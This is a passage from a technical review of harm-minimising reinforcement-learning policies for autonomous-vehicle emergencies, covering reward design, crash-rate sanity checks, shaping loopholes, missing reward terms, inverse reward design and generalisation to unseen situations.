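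The average return over the latest 100 episodes rose until about episode 6,000 and then levelled off at around −10. Training to this point took five hours on an inexpensive graphics card. At six simulated seconds per episode, the car had driven for at most ten hours and met each emergency about 2,000 times. According to Merola and colleagues, it then avoided a collision in almost every episode, though rare mild impacts occurred in some of the hardest ones. It also manoeuvred more sharply when the danger was greater. In one sequence it brakes at the intersection, lets the other vehicle pass and drives on. In another it steers quickly out of the way of the oncoming car.

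The training curve is the only measured result, and it gives little information about crashes. An average of −10 could come from small speed penalties in every episode, or from a 100-point penalty for a crash in one episode out of ten, with the other nine scoring about zero. The paper reports no collision rate, impact speeds or comparison with a car that simply brakes. That comparison would be particularly useful for the first emergency, where braking is often enough.

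There was also no separate test set. The policy reached its plateau on the same three emergencies and five places used throughout training. The starting speeds varied, so it could not succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. Merola and colleagues see its success in three very different emergencies as a sign that it could generalise, but it had practised all three. They describe the driving as jerky at times, probably because the policy has only nine actions, and consider the system unsuitable for real-world use.

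### When full braking makes things worse

Wang and colleagues' policy has a simpler task and much better information. Three vehicles drive in a line, and the first suddenly brakes as hard as it can. A radio message warns the other two. The middle vehicle can respond after 0.5 seconds, and the last brakes fully after 0.8 seconds. The policy controls only the middle vehicle's acceleration, using the positions and speeds of all three.

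In the main tests, the middle vehicle can brake at 7 m/s² and the last at 6 m/s². If the middle vehicle brakes fully, it slows down earlier and harder than the vehicle behind it, which makes a rear-end collision likely. A better strategy uses some of the space in front to leave more room behind.

The reward has four parts:

r = w_h r_collision + w_p r_risk + w_j r_jerk + r_terminal

- r_collision is the harm function. It subtracts the squared closing speed of each collision, multiplied by a weight.
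- r_risk is a penalty that grows as a collision with either neighbour gets closer in time or as the gap shrinks.
- r_jerk penalises abrupt changes in acceleration.
- r_terminal is a bonus for finishing without a collision.

The other three w's are the weights on the first three parts. The risk penalty is reward shaping that applies while the vehicles are still apart.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with full braking and with an earlier analytic method. The analytic method uses formulas to calculate the total harm for every constant deceleration of the middle vehicle, then picks the one with the least harm. They ran 10,000 random emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. They trained their policies with two widely used algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

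| Strategy of the middle vehicle | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm | Harm reduction against full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.91% | 33.59 | 0% |
| Analytic method | 85.20% | 9.88 | 70.59% |
| Hybrid using SAC | 58.96% | 5.70 | 83.02% |
| Hybrid using PPO | 59.74% | 5.62 | 83.26% |

The last two rows show results for hybrids of the learned policy and the analytic method, not for the learned policy alone. The analytic method alone achieved about 85% of the total reduction in harm. The hybrids cut the remaining harm by a little over 40%. They do better because the learned policy can change its braking during the stop, while the analytic method must keep to one deceleration.

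The collision rate was 59%, but a collision was unavoidable in many of these emergencies. At 20 m/s, the last vehicle travels 16 metres before it starts to brake, then needs as much road to stop as the first vehicle did. If the two gaps between the vehicles add up to less than 16 metres, there will be a collision whatever the middle vehicle does. In the test, the gaps added up to 15 metres on average. Allowing for the range of speeds and gaps, we estimate that a collision was unavoidable in about 56% of the emergencies, so the hybrids came within a few percentage points of the lowest possible collision rate.

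The policy performed strongly on a narrow problem. It depends on accurate positions, speeds and braking limits for all three vehicles, and none of the vehicles can steer. The test used the same type of emergency as the training. Wang and colleagues don't state the range of gaps and speeds used in training, so it is unclear whether any test cases fell outside it.

### Choosing between the network and the formula

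The hybrid method makes its choice when the emergency warning arrives. It first calculates the best constant deceleration and the harm it would cause, H*. It then simulates the whole emergency with the network in control and adds up the predicted harm, H_RL. If H_RL is no greater than H*, the network controls the middle vehicle. Otherwise the vehicle uses the constant deceleration.

If the predictions are right, the hybrid can never do worse than the analytic method. But both predictions rely on the same assumptions about how hard each vehicle can brake and when it will start braking. On a wet road both predictions could be wrong, and the hybrid might pick the worse of the two strategies.

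Wang and colleagues tested how well the hybrid performed with a poorly trained network by running 5,000 emergencies with a PPO policy taken from before its training had converged. The network alone crashed in 74.74% of emergencies, compared with 85.26% for the analytic method, but its average harm was higher, at 12.23 compared with 9.85. The hybrid did better than both on each measure, with a collision rate of 59.90% and an average harm of 7.36.

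These figures support the idea, but they do not quite fit the description of the method. The network crashed in 3,737 of the 5,000 emergencies and the analytic method in 4,263, so both must have crashed in at least 3,000 of the same ones. A hybrid that picks one strategy and sticks to it would crash in all of those, yet its reported total is 2,995. The difference is only five, but even 3,000 would mean that at least one strategy crashed in every emergency, which is implausible when some gaps were generous. Perhaps the hybrid switched strategies partway through some emergencies, or the three methods did not face exactly the same ones.

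Wang and colleagues also tested fully trained networks without the analytic method. In their graphs, both networks had lower average harm than the analytic method at every total gap and all three communication delays tested. The hybrid is therefore mainly useful for limiting harm in cases where a network does badly.

### One reward, two manoeuvres

The SAC and PPO policies were trained with the same reward and the same weights and had nearly identical average results, but they did not always drive the same way. In one scenario, the middle vehicle starts at 18 m/s, with one vehicle 5 metres ahead at 22 m/s and another 9 metres behind at 20 m/s. The PPO policy accelerated first and then braked as hard as it could, while the SAC policy slowed down through most of the emergency. PPO kept more distance from the vehicle behind, and SAC kept more distance from the vehicle in front. In another scenario,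 with gaps of 10 and 8 metres and a slower first vehicle, the two policies drove similarly.

The starting positions help explain how both manoeuvres could make sense. We calculate from the braking limits in the main tests that full braking would stop the middle vehicle after about 32 metres. It has to travel 40 to 45 metres to stop between the other two. It can cover the extra distance by speeding up and then braking hard, or by braking more gently from the start. If neither manoeuvre ends in a collision, the harm function scores both as zero. The choice then depends on the smaller reward terms and on how each algorithm happened to learn.

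The two manoeuvres could still differ in safety. The first vehicle is braking for an obstacle, and if it hits the obstacle, it will stop sooner than the policy's model assumes. A middle vehicle that has just accelerated will then hit it harder. Even with the reward formula and the average harm scores, an engineer could not have predicted which policy would accelerate towards a braking vehicle. The comparison covers only one scenario and is between different algorithms, so it doesn't show whether training the same algorithm twice would also produce different manoeuvres.

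### Pedestrians, cyclists and everyday traffic

Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried three dilemmas in CARLA. The traffic lights fail at an intersection, a cyclist swerves into the car's lane, or a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle. The policy chooses among nine actions, like that of Merola and colleagues, but the simulator gives it the exact position, speed and type of each nearby road user. The reward adds up four weighted terms:

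R = ω₁R_injury + ω₂R_passenger + ω₃R_damage + ω₄R_efficiency

The injury penalty depends on impact speed and on how vulnerable the victim is. The passenger term penalises harsh manoeuvres, the damage term penalises damage to the vehicles, and the last term gives a small reward for progress.

The car generally slowed at the failed lights. When it could not avoid a crash there, it often hit another vehicle from the side and avoided pedestrians and cyclists. It usually braked and steered away from the cyclist and the child, and the collisions that still happened were at lower speeds. Vakili and colleagues describe these results only in words and don't report the collision rates and severity they recorded, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

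The abstract describes an improvement over conventional collision avoidance, but the scenario results compare the policy with one that mainly pursues progress along the route. Braking for a child does little to serve that goal, so outperforming this policy is weak evidence of the improvement. Under the harm-minimising policy, the car sometimes braked so abruptly that a following car might have hit it, and it sometimes stopped in the middle of the intersection. Vakili and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds slightly but describe no test on a fourth dilemma.

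*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained three driving policies with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and did not end the episode after these collisions. One policy maximised its forward progress and largely disregarded other road users. Another used a reward based on a written description of a car accident, and it hit about 608 vulnerable road users during training. The description did not carry over from cars to people on foot or on bicycles. None of the three is a harm-minimising policy, but the experiment shows that a policy can learn to drive without learning to avoid people.

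Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, apply a harm function to ordinary driving as well as emergencies. They keep harm separate from the reward. The reward covers speed, progress, smoothness and reaching the destination, with fixed penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The cost is the Bayes, equality and maximin terms that Geisslinger and colleagues used for their planner, added up over the drive. Training looks for the policy π with the highest return J(π) whose expected cost D(π) stays below a limit η:

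max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

The multiplier λ is the weight given to harm. The designer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm raises λ during training while harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below.

Risk is close to zero for most of an ordinary drive, so the network has few examples of danger to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore train it more often on the experiences where its estimates of reward or cost were furthest off. The policy chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, and conventional controllers then steer the car and adjust its speed.

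Li and Okhrin trained and evaluated their policy in a simulator, using traffic that Waymo, the robotaxi company, recorded in six US cities. They report that the policy had lower ethical risk than the methods they compared it with and maintained driving performance. The recorded traffic is more varied than a few scripted emergencies, but the policy drove in simulation and received accurate positions and speeds for the road users around it. The result is not evidence about Waymo's own cars, because Li and Okhrin used only the company's recordings and trained their own policy.

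### What a test on new situations would need

The strongest performance results come from Porav and Newman and from Wang and colleagues, who tested several strategies in large sets of emergencies and published the scores. In both studies, the learned strategies led to much less harm than full braking. The choice of comparison matters, however, because a formula with no learning accounted for most of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' study.

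None of the emergency studies from 2019 onwards describes testing a policy on a type of emergency that was missing from its training. Speeds and gaps vary randomly, making each episode slightly different, so a policy can't score well through simple memorisation. But it could still score well by learning which way to steer at five particular places, without learning to steer away from approaching vehicles.

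An experiment with the design of Merola and colleagues could tell these apart by training the policy on the braking car and the intersection, testing it on the oncoming vehicle, and repeating this with each emergency left out in turn. It could also test the policy in a different simulated town or with less tyre grip. It would need to compare the policy's collision rates and impact speeds with those of a car that simply brakes, because a policy that fails to swerve in a new situation can still score well if braking alone is enough.

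## How can the reward favour the wrong behaviour?

Engineers can find some specification failures by working through the published reward weights by hand, before anyone trains a network. Others only matter once the car encounters a person, an object or a sensor reading that the designer had not considered.

### Checks that need no training

In a 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and developed eight sanity checks for the reward functions used in them. They studied ten of the papers closely and asked most of the authors for missing details.

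| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving as well as for outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Preference order | Does the better of two clearly unequal drives score higher? | 7 of 9 reward functions scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often can the car crash before staying parked scores higher? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old's |
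| Loopholes | Does recurring bad behaviour earn reward? | No blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | Does an outcome that people care about have no term? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers adjust the reward until the policy drove well? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rule for ending an episode? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

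Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward function has a fault. The other four are warnings.

The shaping terms included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane or for not steering straight. Overtaking, staying centred and steering straight usually go with good driving, but there are obvious exceptions. Saving fuel is worth something in itself, so if the weights are right, it is reasonable for a policy to use a little more fuel to reduce collisions. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so a policy that gives up anything of value for it makes the drive worse.

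Designers can shape a reward without changing which policy is best. The best-known method gives every state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the extra return is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and is therefore the same for every policy. A car that drifts away from the centre of its lane and back again gains nothing by it. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping offered such a guarantee, or stated which terms were the real goal and which were hints.

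For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, the simulator that Merola and colleagues used, gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km trip, the car that crashes scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. The crashing car gets 500 points for distance and 3 for the speed gained, and loses 2 for leaving the lane and almost nothing for the collision damage.

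A completed trip scores 1,003, so crashing is still not the best policy. The fault matters when the trip itself is risky, as on an icy night, because staying at home never scores higher than going. The figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths. One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) took up these criticisms. They found no comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward other than the eight checks. They consider the checks hard to apply because driving is too complex for anyone to work out by hand every undesirable behaviour a reward might encourage. They propose starting from programs that generate critical scenarios automatically.

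Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same practices in their review. Most papers add up the reward terms, and two penalise hard braking to improve comfort. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists five works with a braking term meant for comfort. In an emergency policy, such a term would penalise the manoeuvre the policy needs most often. Abouelazm and colleagues did not repeat the crash calculations, so the counts in the table describe papers from 2017 to 2020.

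### How many kilometres per crash?

The third check converts a reward function into a crash rate. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

G_parked = p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at this *indifference point*:

p / (1 − p) = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_parked)

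Each crash also contributes half a trip, so for trips of length L the distance is

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

A reward might give +100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. It would then favour driving over staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once per 15 km. For the reward to favour driving only when the car crashes less than once per 500,000 km, the crash penalty has to be about 50,000 times the trip bonus, or close to −5 million. Designers may choose numbers like +100 and −100 because the penalty seems to balance the bonus.

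The strictest of the nine reward functions came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its harm function subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second, so faster crashes are penalised more. Knox and colleagues calculate that it still favours driving over standing still at up to one collision per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the rate they estimate for the drunk teenager. The distance is so short because the trips are short and slow. The car covers 40 metres at 1.35 m/s, so a crash subtracts about 2,300 points, while a completed trip scores 89 more than standing still, and about 25 completed trips offset one crash. (The appendix lists a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the 1.02 km follows from −2,342, the value the formula gives.) A reward function can therefore penalise severe crashes more heavily and still favour driving that crashes far too often.

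An emergency policy cannot choose to stay parked, but the same equation applies when another safe option replaces parking. Merola and colleagues score impacts from 1 to 100. Suppose braking would certainly cause the lightest impact, while swerving would cause either no collision or the worst one. If we ignore the smaller reward terms, swerving scores higher whenever the chance of the worst crash is below 1%. It would therefore score higher at a chance of one in two hundred, though most people would probably rather scratch a bumper than take that risk.

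Designers can choose less arbitrary weights by expressing everything in money. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to value small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed 10 km trip is worth $20 more than staying at home, the indifference point for fatal crashes is one death per 5.8 million km. People who disagree with this result can dispute either dollar figure directly.

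### Does a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

A policy crashes often when training begins. If the penalty for a crash is 5 million, a policy that crashes on every second trip has an expected return of about −2.5 million per trip, while staying parked has a return of zero. Training therefore correctly favours parking. But parking produces no driving experience to learn from, so the policy never becomes good enough to make driving worthwhile. This is the main objection to realistic penalties and a reason to train with smaller ones.

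Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the policy currently drives. If a completed trip earns 100 points and the policy crashes on one trip in ten, driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the crash penalty is below 900. At one crash in a hundred trips, that threshold is 9,900. They therefore suggest, but did not test, starting with a small penalty and raising it gradually to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive. The lenient phase is then temporary shaping, and the final policy is trained on the real reward. Li and Okhrin's training method automates something similar by raising the weight on harm for as long as harm is above its limit.

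Later experiments confirm that a car can learn to stand still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two baseline methods trained only with a penalty for collisions, one of which settled on speeds close to zero. *CaRL* (2025) notes that if the reward has no term for progress, never moving is optimal as long as the traffic reacts to the car. However, standing still is the best policy under such a reward, so these cases are weak evidence about large penalties combined with a reward for progress. Another baseline in *DriveMind* is closer to the objection. It combines a reward for smooth driving with large safety penalties, and it learned to drive comfortably but often too cautiously.

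Training is also harder when the risk tolerance is very low. A policy that crashes once in 50,000 trips rarely incurs the penalty, so its estimates are based on very few examples. Researchers can add examples by staging emergencies in the simulator. But if emergencies are a thousand times more frequent in training than on the road, crashes carry a thousand times as much weight, so the penalty must be a thousand times smaller to represent the same risk tolerance.

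### Checking the weights of an emergency policy

In the reward function of Merola and colleagues, braking below a minimum speed, v_min, counts as a speed error, which has a weight of 5. The rule presumably keeps the car from learning to stop whenever it can, but stopping is sometimes the right response to an emergency.

If the 5-point penalty applies at every step of 0.1 seconds, two seconds of braking at low speed add up to 20 × 5 = 100 points, the same penalty as for the worst possible crash. Discounting makes the penalty for braking slightly larger than the penalty for the crash. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is about 91 points for braking over the next two seconds and about 82 points for the worst crash two seconds from now.

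A car would rarely incur the whole penalty, because it can release the brake once it has stopped. With v_min at 20 km/h and braking at 8 m/s², the last part of the stop takes 0.7 seconds and incurs a penalty of 35 points. If the penalty for a gentle bump is smaller than that, the reward favours releasing the brake at 20 km/h and rolling into the car in front.

It is impossible to tell whether this happened, because the paper does not give v_min or the exact formula for each step, and the 5 points may apply differently. The distance term is also unclear. At one point per metre, a car travelling at 30 to 60 km/h would earn 50 to 100 points in a six-second episode, which could cancel out the penalty for the worst crash. Merola and colleagues expect a negative return in most episodes, so they probably gave less than one point per metre.

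The average return of about −10 suggests that the trained policy did not often incur large penalties for braking. But a penalty on low-speed braking would produce rare, mild impacts like those that remained. These impacts could equally have been unavoidable. Scoring each one again with the brake held down would show which explanation is correct.

### Shaping terms that stop tracking safety

A shaping term works as long as the behaviour it rewards coincides with safe driving. Under strong optimisation the two tend to diverge, because training reinforces any behaviour that collects the reward, including behaviour the designer didn't foresee. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

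A car rewarded for speed or distance travelled can earn that reward by driving in circles or, as Abouelazm and colleagues note, even by driving away from the destination. Knox and colleagues found no such extreme cases in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed and removed them. They did find a milder case, in which a racing policy failed to take the best line because its reward favoured staying in the middle of the track.

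Another example from their appendix is CIRL, a 2018 driving policy. Its reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, and also 100 points for every tenth of a second the car overlaps the opposite lane. Swerving through an empty oncoming lane for one second therefore loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. The swerve can still score higher because a collision ends the episode, while a car that keeps going at 60 km/h gains 600 points a second. We calculate, ignoring discounting, that the swerve scores higher only if more than a second and a half of the trip remains, so just before the destination the policy gets a higher reward for hitting the pedestrian.

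Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a loophole by taking a recorded drive that contains bad behaviour and changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the edited drive has a lower return, the reward was encouraging the bad behaviour.

Most designers instead watch the policy and adjust the reward. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this process for a simulated car. The first version rewarded the car for every second in motion, and it learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously. The researchers replaced this term with a reward for high speed. They also added a small reward for driving in the rightmost lane, to stop the car from repeatedly switching between two safe lanes. Both changes were reasonable, but the final formula fits the behaviour the researchers saw with one learning algorithm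 in one kind of traffic, and how it will work elsewhere is unknown.

More recent work still adds up weighted terms. *PerlAD* (2026) uses four, for collisions, lane-keeping, progress and distance. A policy trained with the distance term alone had a low driving score because the reward left out the other constraints. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds up terms for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, but gives each simulated vehicle random weights and includes them in the policy's input, so one network learns a range of driving styles. Whoever sets the weights for actual driving therefore sets the risk tolerance, and the indifference calculation is needed at that step as well as in training.

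*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a rare case of researchers looking for loopholes in a published score before training on it. Human raters had labelled up to three possible paths for each traffic situation, and the score measures how close the policy's planned path comes to them. The researchers identified two weaknesses:

- The score checks the path only at 3 and 5 seconds. A plan could pass through the right places at those two moments and wander in between. For training, they check it at every second from 1 to 5.
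- The score uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a policy could learn to aim for the easiest highly rated one. For training, they use a weighted average over all the rated paths, with weights that depend only on the raters' labels and not on anything the policy does.

They kept the original score for the final evaluation, which is a good precaution because the policy had not trained on it directly. However, the two scores are similar enough to share other weaknesses. The policy imitates rated paths and has no harm function, but a harm function could easily have the first weakness. A penalty based on the distance to other vehicles at a few fixed moments would miss a near-collision that happened between those moments.

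### People and objects missing from the formula

If the reward has no term for an outcome, training treats that outcome as neither good nor bad. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) shows this with a toy driving task. A car overtakes slower traffic on a road with several lanes. It loses 20 points for hitting another car and gains 0.5 for each step without a lane change. Injured cats lie in some of the lanes. The car receives the distance to the nearest cat in its own lane and the two next to it, but the reward has no term for cats, so the car has no reason to avoid them and often runs them over.

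Wu and Lin then added a correction based on examples of human behaviour. The learner loses points when it is more likely than people are to do something that people almost never do. It gains points for actions that people usually take but it tends to neglect. The correction grows with the difference between the learner's behaviour and people's. It greatly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant change in car collisions. In a second task, the car should pick up elderly people with dementia stranded in traffic. The corrected learner rescued many more of them but had a slightly lower driving score.

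The "human" examples came from a program that followed rules written by Wu and Lin, so the experiment does not show that real driving data would supply the missing values. One rule put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions, so a harm-minimising policy that learned this order could crash into an occupied car to spare a cat.

A formula can also include people and still leave out what matters about them. The energy formula of Wang and colleagues gives each party a share of the squared closing speed, based on their masses. They never proposed using it for pedestrians, but another designer might, because it can be calculated for any two masses.

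When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's harm is 1,500/1,575 × 100 = 95.2 and the car's is 4.8. This division is sensible, but the total is 100, the same as for hitting another car or a concrete wall at that speed. (The wall has so much mass that the car gets all the harm.) A policy that minimises the total would therefore treat the three collisions as equally bad. If it had to hit either the pedestrian at 9.9 m/s or the other car at 10 m/s, it would choose the pedestrian, because the total would be 98 instead of 100.

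The injury formulas Porav and Newman used in their experiments show how wrong this is. At 10 m/s, they give the pedestrian a 2.5% risk of death. If two cars of equal mass collide at that closing speed, each driver's risk is about 0.06%. The pedestrian's risk is about 20 times the two drivers' combined risk.

The designer needs a separate injury curve for pedestrians, because no single weight on pedestrian collisions works at every speed. By the same formulas, multiplying the score for these collisions by 20 would be right at 20 m/s, but the correct factor would be about 66 at 5 m/s and 9 at 30 m/s.

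### Misjudged inputs and faulty crash models

Even a well-designed reward formula gives a wrong score if its inputs are wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. A perception system classifies the ground, and the reward depends on the class. When the robot reaches lava, the classification is meaningless and the reward is arbitrary, so the robot may drive into it.

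A trained driving policy is less exposed to this problem than the robot, because it does not calculate its reward while driving. The simulator did that during training, using exact data on what the car had hit. The problem is more serious for systems that score their options on the road, such as the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, which does so continuously, and the hybrid method of Wang and colleagues, which does so when the warning arrives. If the sensors misidentify a pedestrian as a roadside sign, these systems calculate the harm of hitting a sign.

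Training on real crashes or near-crashes would bring the problem back for learned policies as well. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a simulator can report collision damage, but that it is extremely difficult to calculate in real scenarios. They recommend the car's own speed at impact as a more practical measure, but a stationary car struck from behind at 80 km/h would then count as suffering almost no harm.

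In a simulator, an error in the crash model can make the reward favour the wrong behaviour. None of the driving studies described here reports a policy that exploited such an error, but optimisation makes it likely. Suppose nine manoeuvres all have a true harm of 50, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The policy picks the manoeuvre with the lowest simulated harm, which will average about 35 because the lowest of nine such errors averages about −15. The true harm is still 50. The simulator underestimates the chosen manoeuvre's harm more than any other's, and the average underestimate grows with the number of manoeuvres the policy can try.

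Errors in a real crash model are systematic, which makes them worse than random errors because a policy can learn to exploit them. A simulator might register only the strongest impact in a collision, so that a long scrape along the side of a bus counts as one light touch. Training would then teach the car to scrape along buses, while its measured harm kept falling. Engineers could check for this by replaying the policy's crashes in a second simulator with a different crash model. If the measured harm rises much more for the policy than for a car that simply brakes, the policy has probably learned to exploit the first simulator.

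### Treating the written reward as evidence

No designer can anticipate every omission, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design*, in which a robot treats its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than taking it literally. That evidence covers only the situations the designer had in mind when writing the function.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w* be the weights that express what the designer really wants, and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote down. The probability of writing w̃ is then

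P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ])

The vector φ counts what happens during a drive, such as collisions of each type or seconds spent in the wrong lane. E[w* · φ] is the average true score of the drives that w̃ produces in training, and β measures how well the designer chooses weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given the w̃ that the designer wrote.

Any two versions of w* that agree about everything in the training environment explain the written formula equally well. For example, a simulator might contain cars but no pedestrians, and the formula might multiply the squared closing speed by 1 for every collision. The designer may have wanted a weight of 0, 1 or 20 for pedestrians. All three fit the training equally well, so the formula is no evidence that the designer wanted a weight of 1 for pedestrians.

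Now the car has to hit either another car at 10 m/s, for a score of 100, or a pedestrian at 9 m/s. Read literally, the formula gives the pedestrian a score of 81, so the car hits the pedestrian. Under the other two weights, the pedestrian scores 0 or 1,620. A cautious planner can choose the option with the lowest worst-case score, which is hitting the other car. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists this rule among several ways to choose cautiously, including comparing each state's reward to that of a fixed reference point.

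Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. They wrote a reward for a map with grass, dirt and a target, then moved the robot to a map with lava. A robot that took the reward literally crossed the lava, while one using their method went around it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, and the robot headed for a target on which both agreed. In the harder versions, the robot had no label for lava and had to infer from raw measurements that the ground was unfamiliar.

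The assumption about designers fits driving research better than it might appear, because researchers who adjust their weights until the car drives well are choosing a formula for its results in training. On this reading, the weight of 0.00002 on collision damage in the CARLA reward is a number that someone found acceptable in a particular simulator, and does not mean that anyone thought crashes were harmless.

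But the method cannot repair a fault that already affects the training situations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) aims to avoid problems in test environments, and its inference assumes that the training behaviour is roughly what the designer wanted. If a penalty on low-speed braking makes the car roll into the vehicle in front during training, the method treats the collision as evidence that the designer approves of it.

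The probabilities also require a lot of computation. An exact calculation has to consider every formula the designer could have written and work out how the robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this with a sample of formulas, which is quick in a grid world. Merola and colleagues' driving network took five hours to train. At that rate, training one for each of 1,000 formulas would take about seven months on one graphics card.

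Caution is also harder for a car than for a robot on a map, which can go around unfamiliar ground or ask for help. A car one second from a collision can do neither, and every manoeuvre available may have a terrible worst-case score. In ordinary traffic, a car that assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar might brake hard for a plastic bag and cause a crash behind it.

There is also no obvious way to confirm that the inferred reward is right. Knox and colleagues point out that this would require knowing the true reward for driving, and nobody knows it. They suggest their own checks as a partial test, so an engineer would still have to work out how many kilometres per crash would be acceptable under the inferred reward.

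## Does the trained policy behave predictably in situations it has not met?

A correct reward formula only shapes the policy in situations that come up during training. In other situations, the car's behaviour depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned. In most of the tests below, driving networks did much worse on roads, obstacles or traffic that were not in their training. The main exception is a policy that drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in training and then did well on streets that were not in its training.

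The policies in these tests imitate other drivers or learn ordinary driving from a reward, and none is trained to minimise harm. The results therefore show how driving networks tend to fail, but not how often a harm-minimising policy would fail in an emergency.

### Estimates where there was no data

Merola and colleagues trained their network at starting speeds of 30 to 60 km/h. At 110 km/h, it would still output nine estimates, but training never corrected them.

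Suppose the true penalty for braking in some emergency is v²/100 points, where v is the speed in km/h, and the training data cover speeds from 30 to 60 km/h. Over that range, the straight line 0.9v − 18.75 stays within 1.5 points of the true curve, so it fits the data almost as well. Many common networks consist of straight pieces joined together, and they tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data. At 110 km/h, the line gives a penalty of about 80 points, but the true penalty is 121. If swerving would lose 100 points and the network estimates that correctly, the car brakes and loses 121 points, because the network's estimate for braking is only 80.

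During training this error would correct itself, because the estimate would fall once the car braked and did worse than estimated. On the road the weights stay fixed, so the car makes the same mistake every time. Picking the highest of nine scores also favours whichever action is most overrated, as it does when a crash model has errors.

### When two actions nearly tie

Suppose a policy can only brake or swerve, and its estimates depend on the gap g to the car in front, in metres:

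brake: 2g − 30

swerve: 0.5g − 15

The car brakes when it has more than 10 metres of room and swerves when it has less, because extra room helps braking more than swerving. Shadows and other small changes in the image also shift the estimates. In the last column of the table, each estimate is assumed to have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Gap | Brake | Swerve | Better action | Chance that the error reverses the choice |
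|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 m | −8.0 | −9.5 | Brake | 2% |
| 10.1 m | −9.8 | −9.95 | Brake | 42% |
| 9.9 m | −10.2 | −10.05 | Swerve | 42% |
| 9.0 m | −12.0 | −10.5 | Swerve | 2% |

If the estimates are right on average, choosing the wrong action at 10.1 metres loses only 0.15 points. But each estimate assumes that the car takes the best actions afterwards, and a policy that decides ten times a second may switch actions a moment later. If the errors in successive images are independent, it will switch almost half the time near the tie. The car might brake, steer and brake again without getting the full benefit of either manoeuvre.

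Engineers can reduce this switching between manoeuvres by making the car keep to its current one unless another scores at least 2 points higher. At 10.1 metres, the random error would then interrupt the braking about once in a thousand decisions. However, the car would react more slowly when swerving really has become better, and its first choice would be no easier to predict. Such switching may also contribute to the jerky driving that Merola and colleagues noticed.

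### Policies that score alike in training

A training procedure is *underspecified* if many different policies would do equally well in it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt a machine learning model's credibility. The two algorithms that learned different braking from the same reward are a small example.

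An engineer can look for underspecification by training the same policy several times with different starting weights and testing each copy on a type of emergency left out of training. If every copy crashes in 2% of familiar emergencies, but the crash rate in the new type ranges from 5% to 60% between copies, the training results don't determine how the car behaves in the new type. Even if the copies agree, they may all have learned the same wrong thing.

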